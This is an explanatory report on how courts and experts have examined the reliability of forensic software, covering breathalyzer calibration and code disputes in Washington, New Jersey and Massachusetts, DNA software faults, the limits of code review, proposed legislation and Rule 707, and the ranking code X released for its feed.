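Justice Alan Page argued in dissent that the code could still be relevant in individual cases, for example if an officer had left a phone near the device. The majority replied that drivers could still call experts on radio interference but could not argue that the code failed to detect it. That distinction is hard to defend, because a jury that hears about interference will naturally ask whether the device would have detected it.

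### Washington: an unfinished review

Washington's state police bought a newer Draeger device, the Alcotest 9510, after Draeger was the only company to bid, according to Slashdot's *Researchers Say a Breathalyzer Has Flaws, Casting Doubt On Countless Convictions*. When a driver disputed a reading from 2015, the defence lawyer Jason Lantz obtained the source code under a protective order. DUI Central reports that he hired Falcon Momot, a security consultant, and Robert Walker, a software engineer who had spent a decade at Microsoft.

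Their preliminary report described flaws that they believed could produce wrong results. Dolan Zimmerman (2018), a law firm, highlighted two that concerned breath temperature. Washington had not installed the part that measures it, and the reviewers thought that a formula in the code meant to correct for it might be inadequate. Warm breath carries more alcohol, and one degree Celsius above the standard temperature can raise a reading by about 6%, so a driver whose result should be 0.079 could get about 0.084.

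The missing sensor could be identified without the code. King had recommended temperature sensors for New Jersey's devices in early 2007, before anyone outside Draeger had read their software. Insurance Journal's *N.J. Weighs Reliability of Drunk Driver Testing Machine* (2007) reported that he wanted all readings cut by 6.58% until the state fitted them. New Jersey's supreme court disagreed, finding little evidence that warm breath led to overstated blood alcohol results. To learn the formula, however, a reviewer would need the code or at least a full description of the algorithm. Testing would then show whether the formula gave wrong readings.

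The review ended before it could establish whether any driver's result was wrong. After the report circulated among defence lawyers at a conference in 2017, Draeger sent a cease-and-desist letter claiming that the report violated the protective order. Techdirt's *Researchers Find Breathalyzers To Be Just More Faulty Cop Tech* objected that the report contained no source code. The legal pressure stopped the work, according to Chesbro on Security (2018). The findings are therefore weak evidence either way on whether the 9510 gives wrong readings. The state could not easily have commissioned its own review, because the licence in Dräger (2014), the device's technical manual, forbids buyers to decompile the software or try to derive its source code.

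### Washington: rounding and truncation

The 9510 later caused a much larger dispute over one decimal place. Like the 7110, it produces four readings and checks whether they agree. Washington's 2010 rule required the mean of the four readings to be rounded to four decimal places, and each reading to be within 10% of that mean. The device truncated the mean instead, dropping the extra digits.

Suppose that a driver's readings are 0.080, 0.080, 0.080 and 0.091, with a mean of 0.08275:

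| | Rounded, as the rule required | Truncated, as the device did |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.0828 | 0.0827 |
| Upper limit (mean × 1.1) | 0.09108 | 0.09097 |
| Is 0.091 within it? | Yes | No |

Here the device rejects a test that the rule would accept, which helps the driver. The device can also accept a test that the rule would reject. With readings of 0.083, 0.095, 0.095 and 0.096, the mean is 0.09225. Rounding gives a lower limit of 0.08307, so the reading of 0.083 fails and the test is invalid. Truncating gives 0.08298, and the same test passes. The two methods disagree only when a reading is almost exactly at the edge of the range, so very few drivers can have been affected. Neither method changes any of the four readings.

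The mismatch was visible in the state's own documents. According to findings published by Kitsap County, the state toxicologist's purchase specifications called for truncation, while the toxicologist's rule called for rounding. The exhibits listed in Kitsap County District Court's *Dräger Order & Findings* include the specifications from 2008, an interview from January 2016 and a "quality variance incident" from November 2017. These exhibits suggest that the defence proved its case from state records and testimony. Source code could have confirmed what the device did, but would not have shown that this broke the rule.

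The case that tested the mismatch began in May 2020, when Austin Keller drove into a ditch and failed a breath test. In June 2022 the district court excluded Alcotest results from his and every other drunk-driving case before it. The judges especially criticized the toxicologist, who they found had known about the problem for more than a decade. According to The Chronicle's *Court throws out breathalyzer data, says machines don't comply with Washington law*, they also found that the toxicologist's office had submitted false or misleading declarations in tens of thousands of cases.

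The Washington Supreme Court (2024) took a different view in April 2024, ruling seven to two that state law did not require the machine itself to do the calculation, as The Daily Herald reported in *WA high court*. Under that ruling, someone can calculate the rounded mean from the four printed readings, much as New Jersey's prosecutors did with their worksheets. This is sensible, since anyone can correct the discrepancy with a calculator. It does not excuse the declarations, and the Washington Court of Appeals (2025) later described one of the toxicologist's affidavits as "partially false".

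Drivers in Kitsap County won a broad exclusion over a mismatch that hardly ever affected a result, and lost it less than two years later. The state has since replaced the 2010 version of the rule. In 2023 it also revised the 9510's software for the first time since 2017, but the changes did not alter the measuring algorithms, according to a State Patrol memo, *Draeger Software Validation* (Harbour, 2023).

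## Breathalyzer calibration failures in New Jersey and Massachusetts

In November 2018, ten years after its ruling on the Alcotest's source code, New Jersey's supreme court issued a decision that undermined more than 20,000 breath tests. The reason was that a state police sergeant had skipped a temperature check when calibrating the devices, not a problem with the software. In Massachusetts, a judge who had heard evidence on the code of a newer Alcotest accepted that the device could give reliable results. The courts there still excluded nearly eight years of test results because of how the state had calibrated its devices and because it had withheld records of failed calibrations.

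### New Jersey: the skipped thermometer

Calibration sets how much alcohol a given signal inside a breathalyzer stands for. In New Jersey, a specially trained police officer called a coordinator visits each Alcotest 7110 at least once every six months. The main steps are these:

1. Heat solutions of known alcohol content in glass jars for an hour.
2. Check with a separate thermometer that each solution is within 0.2 degrees of 34 °C, the accepted temperature of human breath.
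3. Feed vapour from the 0.10 solution into the device, which adjusts itself to report that vapour as 0.10.
4. Test the device on vapour from solutions of other strengths, then sign a certificate.

The temperature matters because a warmer solution gives off more alcohol. If the solution is too cold, its vapour is weaker than the label implies, and a device that adjusts to it will read too high afterwards. *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018), the New Jersey ruling, cites a defence expert who put the effect at 7% for an undetected error of one degree. A driver whose true result was 0.075 would then get about 0.080, enough for a conviction. (The court's own example says 0.082.)

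The thermometer in step 2 must be traceable to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that maintains measurement standards, so that its margin of error is known. Two other probes measure the temperature during calibration, but Draeger makes and calibrates both. Thomas Brettell, who wrote the procedure when he ran the state's forensic laboratories, testified that he added the NIST-traceable thermometer in case Draeger's laboratory made a mistake.

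Sergeant Marc Dennis calibrated devices for seven years, mainly in five counties. In October 2015 his supervisor, Thomas Snyder, learned that Dennis might be skipping the thermometer check, confronted him and stopped him from calibrating more devices. An internal investigation concluded that Dennis had knowingly skipped the check on three devices, although he had certified that he followed the procedure.

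The state took about a year to notify the drivers. Eileen Cassidy pleaded guilty to drunk driving in September 2016, solely because of a reading from an Alcotest that Dennis had calibrated. The state could not establish whether he had used the thermometer. Snyder had confronted Dennis eleven months before her plea, and prosecutors charged Dennis eleven days after it.

The state argued that the thermometer was a redundant precaution, because ten things would have to go wrong at once for a bad calibration to be missed. Joseph Lisa, a retired judge whom the court appointed to hear the evidence, found that three fairly minor errors would be enough. The court adopted his findings and held that results from any Alcotest calibrated without a NIST-traceable thermometer were inadmissible. It told the state to notify everyone affected, relaxed the five-year limit on challenging old convictions and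 vacated Cassidy's conviction, although she had died by then.

The court based its ruling in *Cassidy* on doubt about the readings, without finding that any particular one was wrong. It was stricter about calibration than it had been about software in 2008, when it accepted poorly written code because nobody had shown that the style affected results. This time, an error of unknown size was enough to reject the readings. One reason for the difference is that scientists generally accept NIST's standards for thermometers, while the court had declined to impose any standard on the code.

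#### Finding the drivers

To identify the drivers, the state searched a database of Alcotest records and found 27,833 occasions when police had asked someone to blow into a device that Dennis had calibrated. The device produced a reading on 20,667 of those occasions. More than 13,000 of these cases ended in a finding of guilt, according to an order the New Jersey Supreme Court (2019) issued two months after *Cassidy*.

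In *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024), the court acknowledged that the list was incomplete. Court staff had also failed to find addresses for 1,471 of its entries. Zingis faced a heavier sentence for drunk driving because of a 2012 conviction, and prosecutors argued that Dennis could not have affected that conviction because Zingis had never received a notice. The missing notice did not prove this, but the test records and Dennis's calibration files did, by showing that someone else had calibrated the device.

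The court ordered the state to publish those files, along with a spreadsheet of 236,664 test records without names. The state released records in early 2025, according to Lee (2025), a reporter for News 12. Until then, a driver who suspected that Dennis had calibrated the device in an old case could pay to search a public database, but had no complete set of his calibration documents to check. The state police did not have a complete set in their own office either, so in 2023 Snyder had to send coordinators to collect copies kept with the devices.

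Accounts differ on whether Dennis went to prison for the skipped checks. Lee reports that he received five years in 2023 for tampering. But the prison sentence the New Jersey Attorney General's Office (2023) announced that March was for using a police identification card to get out of traffic stops.

### Massachusetts: the missing worksheets

The Massachusetts dispute began when a group of defendants argued that the Alcotest 7110's source code, together with other deficiencies, made its results unreliable. Until 2015, the state's courts admitted breath tests almost automatically because a statute made them admissible. In *Commonwealth v. Camblin*, the state's highest court agreed that a breath test is scientific evidence and that defendants could challenge its reliability at a hearing.

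By that time police were using the Alcotest 9510, the model whose code review in Washington had stopped early. Courts combined about 600 challenges to it into one case, *Commonwealth v. Ananias*, under Judge Robert Brennan, and put thousands of other prosecutions on hold. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court recounts what followed in *Commonwealth vs. Lindsey A. Hallinan* (2023).

Brennan heard ten days of expert testimony in January 2017. The issues included whether the 9510's source code produced accurate results and whether the state's method of annual calibration was sound, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Decision casts doubt on ‘thousands’ of OUI cases* (2017). In February he found that the device could produce scientifically reliable results, so the challenge to the code did not keep the evidence out. Like the rulings on DNA software, this finding does not show that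 the code had no faults.

The defendants had more success challenging calibration. The Office of Alcohol Testing, a four-person unit of the state police laboratory, had no written calibration procedure until September 2014, and its scientists had learned the method by "word of mouth around the lab". If a device failed, they let it rest and tried again, sending it to the manufacturer only after a second failure. Brennan excluded results from devices calibrated before the written procedure, unless prosecutors could show that the particular device had been sound.

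Prosecutors tried to do this by calling the office's scientists as witnesses. At one of these hearings, in August 2017, a judge found that the office had not disclosed worksheets showing that the device in question had failed parts of its calibration. Around the same time, the *Ananias* defendants received a reply to a public records request. It contained far more of these documents than the office had produced for Brennan, who had ordered it to hand over every calibration worksheet since 2011. The two sides later agreed on how many it had held back:

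| | Worksheets | Reporting a failure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced before the 2017 hearing | 1,976 | 11 | 0.6% |
| Withheld | 432 | 432 | 100% |
| Total | 2,408 | 443 | 18% |

The experts at the hearing had therefore worked from records in which calibration almost never failed. Melissa O'Meara, who ran the office, had told her staff to leave out failed worksheets. She told state investigators that these worksheets had no value as evidence because no device went into use until it had passed. Her point is reasonable for a single device, but if nearly one worksheet in five recorded a failure, an expert would want to know why, and whether a device that passed after a rest was likely to stay accurate.

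#### What the defendants got

In January 2019 Brennan extended the exclusion until the state met seven conditions, which it did that April. The conditions covered the office's application for accreditation, its handling of requests for evidence, staff training and the publication of documents online, but not the software. Massachusetts still trains its officers on the 9510, as the State Police's *Breath Test Operator’s Manual* (2026) shows.

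The exclusion covers tests from June 2011 to 18 April 2019. The often-quoted figure of 27,000 is the approximate number of defendants the state notified because their cases had unfavorable outcomes, not the total number of excluded tests.

In 2023 the Supreme Judicial Court made it easier for these defendants to reopen their cases. Lindsey Hallinan had admitted to a drunk-driving charge in 2013, after her lawyer judged that a reading of 0.23 made the case unwinnable. A judge refused to let her withdraw the admission, partly because she had never asked for the withheld records. The higher court reversed that decision and ruled that courts must presume egregious government misconduct in every case where a 9510 test from the excluded period contributed to a guilty plea or a trial conviction. Defendants who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have done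 so had they known of the misconduct.

The court declined to dismiss the cases, because prosecutors can prove drunk driving without a breath test, for example through an officer's observations. It also ruled that a defendant convicted again could not receive a heavier sentence than before, provided the first sentence was lawful. Hallinan's first sentence was unlawful because it was too lenient for a second offence, so the court let her drop her request and keep the original outcome. Relief has not been automatic since then. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *SJC* (2025) reports a ruling that another driver needed an evidentiary hearing before he could withdraw his plea.

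### Why reading the code could not reveal either failure

A breathalyzer's program contains the instructions for using a calibration value, but the value itself comes from the individual device. In simplified form, the calculation is:

reported alcohol = measured signal × calibration factor

Suppose a coordinator calibrates one device against a solution at the correct temperature of 34 °C and another against a solution at 33 °C. The second device will store a factor about 7% too high, even though both devices run the same correct line of code. An expert who extracted the stored factor still would not know how warm the solution had been during calibration.

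New Jersey's devices were still running software version 3.11 in 2018, the version in use at the time of the 2008 ruling. They therefore lacked the corrections the court had ordered in that ruling, including the repair of the buffer overflow. In 2013 the court had excused the state from making some of these changes, including one that would have made the device print the thermometer's serial number on its calibration documents. Coordinators wrote the number by hand instead, which did not prove that they had used that thermometer.

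Source code could still help assess the effects of a skipped check. The state's argument in *Cassidy* depended partly on what the Alcotest would detect by itself. Brian Shaffer, the Draeger programmer who had testified about the code in the earlier case, explained how the device converts a probe's signal into a temperature. A reader of the code could have tested such claims, but would first have needed to know that someone had skipped the check.

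Full disclosure of calibration records would have exposed the failures in Massachusetts but not in New Jersey. The Massachusetts worksheets were accurate, but the office hid the ones that showed problems. In New Jersey, Dennis's certificates stated that he had done everything required, so a defendant who obtained one would have seen a device that had passed. The New Jersey court recommended that coordinators write down the thermometer's actual readings in future. A dishonest coordinator could still invent a reading, but a blank space on the form would expose a careless one.

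### Did the fight over code bring the records out?

In Massachusetts, the argument about the 7110's code led indirectly to the discovery of the omission. It won defendants the right to a hearing on reliability, which led to the combined case and to Brennan's order for the worksheets. His first ruling then meant prosecutors had to defend individual devices, which brought the office's scientists into court, where the omission came to light. The public records request might have exposed it anyway, since anyone could have filed one, but the people who filed this one were defendants in *Ananias* and knew what the office had been ordered to produce.

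Requests for records alone had achieved much less. The office's form let prosecutors request four kinds of document, and the office demanded a court order for anything else. In two earlier cases, judges ordered it to hand over maintenance, testing or repair records, and it left some out without anyone noticing. Hundreds of defendants acting together, with experts and a judge assigned to their case, were much better placed to notice missing records than a single defendant, who had nothing to compare the office's answer with.

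None of this required the defendants to find a fault in the code, or even to read it. A challenge aimed only at calibration could have led to the same hearing if the courts had allowed one. The dispute over code was useful because it led the state's highest court to stop treating breath tests as automatically admissible.

The link is weaker in New Jersey, where a supervisor discovered the skipped check. In the litigation that led to the 2008 ruling, the defendants concentrated on the science and the software and did not dispute the calibration procedure. Still, the ruling affected how the state handled the discovery. It had made the court's approval of the Alcotest depend on proof of proper calibration, so the state could not treat the lapse as an internal matter, even though it doubted that the thermometer was scientifically necessary. When investigators first asked the police unit responsible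 for calibration, the unit told them that it did not keep copies of its coordinators' documents. They later traced the 20,667 tests using a database that the 2008 ruling had ordered the state to create.

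## What the forensic cases show together

Ten errors account for most of what the disputes over DNA software and breathalyzers revealed. Noticing an error and finding its cause were usually separate steps, often taken by different people, so the table lists them separately.

| Error | What outsiders had | First sign | What located the cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FST: dropped loci | Code, under a court order; validation figures on paper | A rerun sample gave a different ratio | Defence experts reading the code | No repair; no known review of past cases |
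| STRmix: Queensland fault | The working program | Laboratory staff saw two ratios that should have agreed | The developers' investigation | Repair within two weeks; new statements |
| EuroForMix: stutter index | Public code | Comparison with STRmix | The developer reading his own code | Repaired version, with advice to switch |
| Lab Retriever: wrong frequencies, dropout floor | Public code | Recalculation of the simplest kind of sample | The testers and one of the developers | Immediate correction |
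| Alcotest 7110: buffer overflow | Code, under a court order | The manufacturer's expert reading the code | The same reading | Worksheets for pending cases; ordered repair still missing in 2018 |
| Alcotest 7110: doubled tolerance | Testimony and test results | Hearings held without the code | A state official's testimony | Worksheets; order to restore the narrower range |
| Intoxilyzer 5000EN: good breaths rejected | Laboratory emails and tests | State staff using the device | The manufacturer, by one expert's account | Reports excluded unless other evidence supported them |
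| Alcotest 9510: truncated mean | State records | The state toxicologist knew for years | Specifications that contradicted the state's rule | Exclusion in one county, later overturned |
| New Jersey: skipped thermometer check | Certificates that concealed it | A police supervisor | An internal investigation | Over 20,000 readings in doubt; old convictions open to challenge |
| Massachusetts: withheld calibration failures | Incomplete records | A hearing on one device and a records request | Comparison of the two sets of worksheets | Nearly eight years of tests excluded |

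Only the buffer overflow was found by reading code. People noticed most of the other errors when two figures that should have agreed did not, such as two ratios for the same person. For FST, the second figure came from records that the laboratory had released on paper years earlier.

Reading code did more to explain errors than to reveal them. The Volkswagen emissions scandal, which Buckleton and colleagues discuss alongside the DNA cases, followed the same pattern. Arvind Thiruvengadam, an engineer at West Virginia University, tested two of the company's diesel cars on the road and found that they emitted more than the company claimed. A team led by Kirill Levchenko, a computer scientist in San Diego, later obtained copies of the cars' code from the company's maintenance website and from enthusiasts' forums. One section, labelled "acoustic condition", detected when a car was being tested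 in a laboratory and turned on the emissions controls. The code provided evidence that the company had deliberately arranged the excess pollution found in the road tests. Evidence of intent matters for the last step of accountability, where someone has to answer for the error.

Among the DNA and breathalyzer cases, the FST experts were the only outsiders who traced an error in the code to its cause without the developer's help. The developers of the other DNA programs helped find the causes of errors and corrected them quickly. Outsiders therefore need the code most when a developer will not investigate or denies that anything is wrong, as New York's laboratory did.

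### Whether code review works

Buckleton and colleagues describe eighteen faults in released DNA programs, fourteen of them in STRmix, and report that testing, use or recalculation revealed every one. They conclude that code review alone is ineffective for finding faults. In 2016, a commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics, whose members included Buckleton, similarly said it did not consider reading source code "a useful fact-finding measure in a legal setting", although it thought developers should provide the code if a court asked.

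Few outsiders have had a proper chance to find anything, however. Of the 24 state prosecutions on Cybergenetics' list, only two had an order for access that no higher court reversed. Suppose that an expert who gets access has an even chance of seeing enough of the code, an even chance of then spotting a particular fault, and an even chance of being free to report it. The probability that the fault comes to light this way in any one case is:

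2/24 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 1%

The three 50% probabilities are invented, but they are not especially pessimistic given the terms on which reviewers could examine the code in these cases. A program could have a serious fault and still be used in dozens of prosecutions without a reviewer reporting it.

Three reviews provide a better test of code review, because experts had substantial access and other people could examine their findings. In New York, reviewers of FST's code found the rule that dropped loci. New Jersey's review of the Alcotest 7110 found the buffer overflow, which Buckleton and colleagues do not include in their survey. The main reviewer of Minnesota's Intoxilyzer concluded that it measured alcohol correctly. Finding faults in two of three systems is a respectable record, but the sample is tiny, and a test had already indicated a problem with FST. Both New Jersey teams also overlooked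 the correction for ageing fuel cells, and three inspections of STRmix missed faults that existed at the time.

The STRmix tally is also limited because it counts only faults in released versions. Buckleton and colleagues write that programmers review code continuously as they develop it. Faults they catch by reading before release never appear on the public list, so the tally cannot measure how many faults reading prevents. The developers also decide what counts as a fault. Taylor and colleagues declared that they do not profit personally from STRmix, which reduces the concern about bias, but their professional reputations still depend on it.

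Some faults found by testing might also have been found by reading the code. In the 1980s, NASA's satellite software left out ozone readings that differed too much from what scientists expected, and so failed to report the large loss of ozone over Antarctica. A British team discovered the loss with instruments on the ground. Buckleton and colleagues argue that no amount of code review would have exposed the error, since the software worked as intended. But a reader would have seen a rule for discarding unusual readings and could have asked what justified it. Measurements would still have been needed to show that the rule was wrong.

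The radiation machine Therac-25 is a better example for their side. One routine checked whether the operator had changed the settings, but only while a flag was on. The program turned the flag off after positioning the first of two magnets, so it missed changes made while the second was moving. Buckleton and colleagues print a simplified version of the code, about twenty lines long, and challenge readers to find the mistake. Most readers would probably fail. A professional reviewer would have a better chance, because reviewers routinely check when a program sets and clears each flag. Still, this was only one of at least four faults that could cause an overdose.

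Published code does not guarantee that anyone will look. The security program Kerberos, whose code was public, generated its secret keys from numbers that an attacker could guess within seconds. People identified the weakness in 1988, and the next year programmers added a better generator to the code but never connected it to the rest of the program. Everyone assumed the new generator was working until someone rediscovered the problem in 1995, though a brief look at the code would have shown that nothing used it.

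Advocates of disclosure have overstated their evidence too. In their brief supporting Lafon Ellis, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and ACLU of Pennsylvania wrote that independent researchers had analysed STRmix and found errors that created false results in 60 Queensland cases. The developers say that staff at the Queensland laboratory noticed the problem while using the program, and that the likelihood ratio changed in 23 of the 60 cases. The example supports giving more people a working copy of the program, but it does little to support the brief's claim that reviewing source code is irreplaceable.

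### What an average fault rate leaves out

In *United States v. Anderson*, Bove gave no weight to a defence expert's average of six errors per thousand lines of code. Applied to TrueAllele's 170,000 lines, that gives:

170,000 ÷ 1,000 × 6 = 1,020 errors

Perlin conceded that it was "hypothetically possible" for such an error to affect a likelihood ratio, but said extensive testing had produced no such effect.

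The average does not show how many errors change a reported result. TrueAllele would have 51 such errors if one in 20 did, but probably none if only one in 10,000 did. Industry averages also cover many kinds of program, and they count an error in displaying a menu the same as an error in a formula.

Taylor and colleagues argue that most programming errors mislead nobody because the program crashes or fails to give an answer. Others produce an obviously impossible result, such as a probability greater than one. The dangerous errors produce a wrong but plausible number. Even then, they say, the consequences are arguably minimal if the change is small compared with the natural variation in results. That comparison can be misleading because random variation moves a ratio up in some runs and down in others, whereas a fault can push every affected ratio the same way, as the Queensland fault did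 in South Australia and New Zealand.

An error's effect also depends on how often the program runs the faulty code. The conditions for the Queensland fault arose in fewer than one in a thousand of South Australia's calculations. A raw count of potential errors can be a poor measure of how many affect results. In New Jersey, the defence publicised 19,400 potential errors in the Alcotest 7110, and the court found one coding fault that could make a report wrong. Most of the 19,400 were probably automated warnings, so the proportion can't be applied to TrueAllele.

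### AI code review and formal verification

Perlin's estimate that reading TrueAllele's code would take eight and a half years was already doubtful in 2021. It is now obsolete, because agents built on language models can translate programs of that size from one programming language to another in days.

An AI agent that translates a program faithfully will also translate its faults, so translation is no substitute for an audit. But a defence expert could use such an agent to generate tests for every branch of a calculation, or to build a second program from the vendor's published method and compare its results with the vendor's on thousands of samples. The comparison would need the vendor's executable but not its source code, and it would come close to the independent recalculation that Bellovin and colleagues would accept in place of disclosure. If the results disagreed, the expert would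 have a specific reason to ask for the code.

Protective orders written for human readers may prevent experts from using AI tools. Under the order in *State v. Pickett*, experts may inspect and search TrueAllele's code only on an offline computer, so they could not send it to a commercial AI service. A court could let them run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on the same computer and still protect the code's secrecy just as well.

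AI has also reduced the work needed for formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that code meets a written specification. Unlike a test, such a proof covers every input within its stated limits. It might show, for example, that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Specialists once needed years to write such proofs for a large program, and AI models can now write many of them.

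An attempt to prove memory safety would have exposed the Alcotest's buffer overflow, because the program stored six readings in space for four. A similar attempt to prove that numbers stay within their size limits would have exposed STRmix's counter fault. For most of the other errors, the outcome depends on the specification. An attempt to prove that FST followed its published method would have failed at the function that dropped loci, but the proof would have succeeded if the laboratory had written the specification from the finished code. New Jersey's doubled tolerance would also have met its specification, because the state had requested the change.

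It is harder to judge whether a specification would have covered the Queensland fault. The developers had not thought to test the conditions that caused it, so they might not have thought to specify them either. A specification that gave the general formula for the ratio would have covered those conditions. But it would be difficult to write one for the whole of STRmix, because the program uses random steps and even a correct version can give different answers when run twice on the same data.

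Formal verification does not check whether the statistical model suits the evidence. A program can calculate a ratio exactly as specified and still mislead a jury if the analyst has assumed the wrong number of contributors. Whoever writes the proof also needs access to the code. The vendor could write it, publish the specification, and let an outside firm check the proof in confidence. A defendant would then know what the firm had verified and could dispute whether it was the right thing to verify.

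### What reformers proposed

In September 2019, Representative Mark Takano of California introduced the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act. EPIC's *Bill Introduced to Regulate Forensic Algorithms* (2019) explains that the bill would have stopped developers from using trade secret privileges to withhold evidence from defendants. It would also have set federal standards for forensic software, addressing accuracy, bias, precision and reproducibility. The standards would have included public documentation of a program's purpose, development and internal testing, and the source of any training data.

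Takano reintroduced the bill with Dwight Evans of Pennsylvania in 2021 and again in February 2024. Rep. Mark Takano's office (2024) described the problem as people "being convicted without having the chance to see or challenge the source code". The 2024 version would have required NIST, the federal measurement agency, to create and maintain testing standards, including for software that uses AI. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the 2024 bill as defunct (*Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act of 2024*, 2024).

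The bill's mix of access and testing fits the record better than a right to source code alone would. Access would have helped the many defendants who asked for TrueAllele's code and were refused by courts. An honest account of FST's development would have revealed the dropped loci without anyone reading the code. But software standards would not have prevented a New Jersey police sergeant's failure to use his thermometer.

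NIST reviewed how laboratories interpret DNA mixtures, publishing a draft in June 2021 and the final report in December 2024. As Bove noted in *Anderson*, both versions found too little publicly available data for an "external and independent assessment" of probabilistic genotyping. The draft also expressed concern that there were no "established and accepted criteria" for complex mixtures containing little DNA, but NIST removed that passage from the final report.

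The Ninth Circuit had already relied largely on the draft in *United States v. Russell* (2024), when it decided that a trial judge's error in admitting STRmix evidence without a Daubert hearing was not harmless. Bove did not find *Russell* persuasive, partly because the final report had dropped the concern about criteria. He added that courts had never treated external review beyond peer review as decisive under Daubert. NIST's remaining criticism still matters for accountability, and a vendor could answer it by publishing the data from its validation studies, without giving up a trade secret. Matthews and colleagues needed FST's validation samples as well as its code to count how many mixtures the function had affected.

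The federal courts' proposal concerns AI. Rule 702 already requires an expert witness who relies on a program to show that its methods are reliable, but it does not clearly apply when a witness simply operates a program and reports the result. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, gives the extreme example that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit (abstract reprinted in Legal Theory Blog, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026).

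An advisory committee of judges and lawyers drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. One member, Valerie Caproni, was the judge who had ordered the disclosure of FST's code. The committee released the draft for comment in August 2025, held two hearings, and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026). Furman (2026), the committee's chair, describes the reaction as mixed in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*. Some commentators saw no problem yet, while others, including the ACLU, said that prosecutors were already presenting AI output without experts. Most thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

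In May 2026 the committee revised the rule but decided not to publish it for further comment. The new version covers only artificial intelligence and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* by LCJ, a coalition of companies and defence lawyers. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

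Rule 707 would have changed little in the disputes over DNA software, because an expert almost always presented the results. It also would not bind state courts, which heard nearly all of the breathalyzer cases. Its draft committee note is more useful as a guide to what judges might ask for. The note's list of considerations does not mention source code, but it covers whether developers have validated a system in circumstances similar to the case, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access to it, for example through research licences. Such a licence would have helped the chemist at Seton Hall who tried to buy an Alcotest.

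The note also says that when nobody can explain an AI system's reasoning, a judge should usually find that the side offering its output as evidence has not shown that output to be reliable. That side can still succeed if an expert describes how the developers trained the system and shows, for example through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Vendors of DNA software made much the same argument when they offered validation studies instead of source code.

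## X's feed and Rotterdam's welfare model: learned systems released with and without their parameters

A breathalyzer's source code does not contain its calibration factor, which is a single number. A learned system can depend on billions of numbers that are not in its source code. Its developers write one program that makes predictions using adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and another that adjusts them until the predictions fit a large set of examples. Neither program contains the resulting rule, which nobody writes down.

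The smallest example is a single unit of a neural network. It takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, and one line of code describes it:

output 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b is above zero, and 0 otherwise

Training chooses w1, w2 and b. Suppose that it sets w1 and w2 to 1. The unit's behaviour then depends on b:

| x1 | x2 | Sum if b = -1.5 | Output | Sum if b = -0.5 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
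| 0 | 0 | -1.5 | 0 | -0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | -0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |

The unit computes AND when b is -1.5, because both inputs have to be 1, and OR when b is -0.5, because one is enough. If the inputs stood for "missed an appointment" and "has debts", and an output of 1 meant "investigate", the AND version would flag only people with both problems, while the OR version would flag anyone with either. An expert who had only the line of code could not tell which version an agency was using.

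Large models have the same gap on a much bigger scale. Grok-1, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2024, has 314 billion weights, and the code that runs it is a few thousand lines long. The largest open-weight models now have a trillion weights or more. Anyone with the weights can run such a model, and researchers can try to work out what its parts do.

### What X published in 2023 and 2025

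In March 2023 Twitter, soon renamed X, published much of the code behind its For You feed. Each time a user opened the feed, the system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts, roughly half of them from accounts the user followed, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026). A machine-learning model estimated how likely the user was to like each post, reply to it or otherwise engage with it. The system multiplied each probability by a ranking weight and summed the results. These ranking weights are separate from the model's learned weights. There are only a few dozen of them, and the company's staff can change them at any time.

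A former Facebook data scientist, Jeff Allen, found the 2023 ranking weights in a documentation file. Researchers at New York University's CSMaP, a centre that studies social media and politics, thought this was probably the most important thing the release revealed. A like counted 0.5 and a reply 13.5, so one reply was worth 27 likes. Suppose that a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, and that the figures for post B are 20% and 0.2%:

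A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185

B: 0.5 × 0.20 + 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.127

Post A ranks higher. In August 2026 X published new ranking weights, with 5.0 for a reply. If a like still counted 0.5, A would score 0.100 and B 0.110, so B would rank higher. The weights show what the company rewards, but nobody can calculate a real post's score without the probabilities, and Twitter did not release the models that produced them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, explained for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the models had learned from users' past behaviour how to rank posts, which Twitter's engineers had not specified in the code.

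Readers did find some hand-written rules. If an author paid for a blue checkmark, the 2023 code multiplied the scores of their posts by 4 for followers and by 2 for everyone else. Narayanan cautioned that readers could not tell from these multipliers how much further the posts travelled. Doubling a score might lift a post from fortieth place to fifth, or make no difference, depending on the scores of competing posts.

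Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, give the most thorough account of what a reader can learn from the code X released in 2025, which runs to about 615,000 lines. Starting from the finished feed, they traced each decision back to the component that made it, and set aside code that the running system never reaches. At 13 points, the code depended on something X had not published. The models that score posts were missing, and all 30 ranking weights had a default value of 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero. X sets the real values in the live system and can vary them between groups of users.

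The code showed some rules in full, such as the one that discarded any post more than 48 hours old before scoring. Other rules were only partly visible. A reply from someone the user did not follow lost a quarter of its score twice, leaving 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%, unless a live setting changed those factors. In 2023, readers could see the size of the boost for paying authors. Two years later, the fixed boosts had been removed or remained only in code that no longer ran, but the system still passed an author's checkmark to the ranking model. Readers could not tell whether the model had learned to favour paying authors, penalise them or ignore them.

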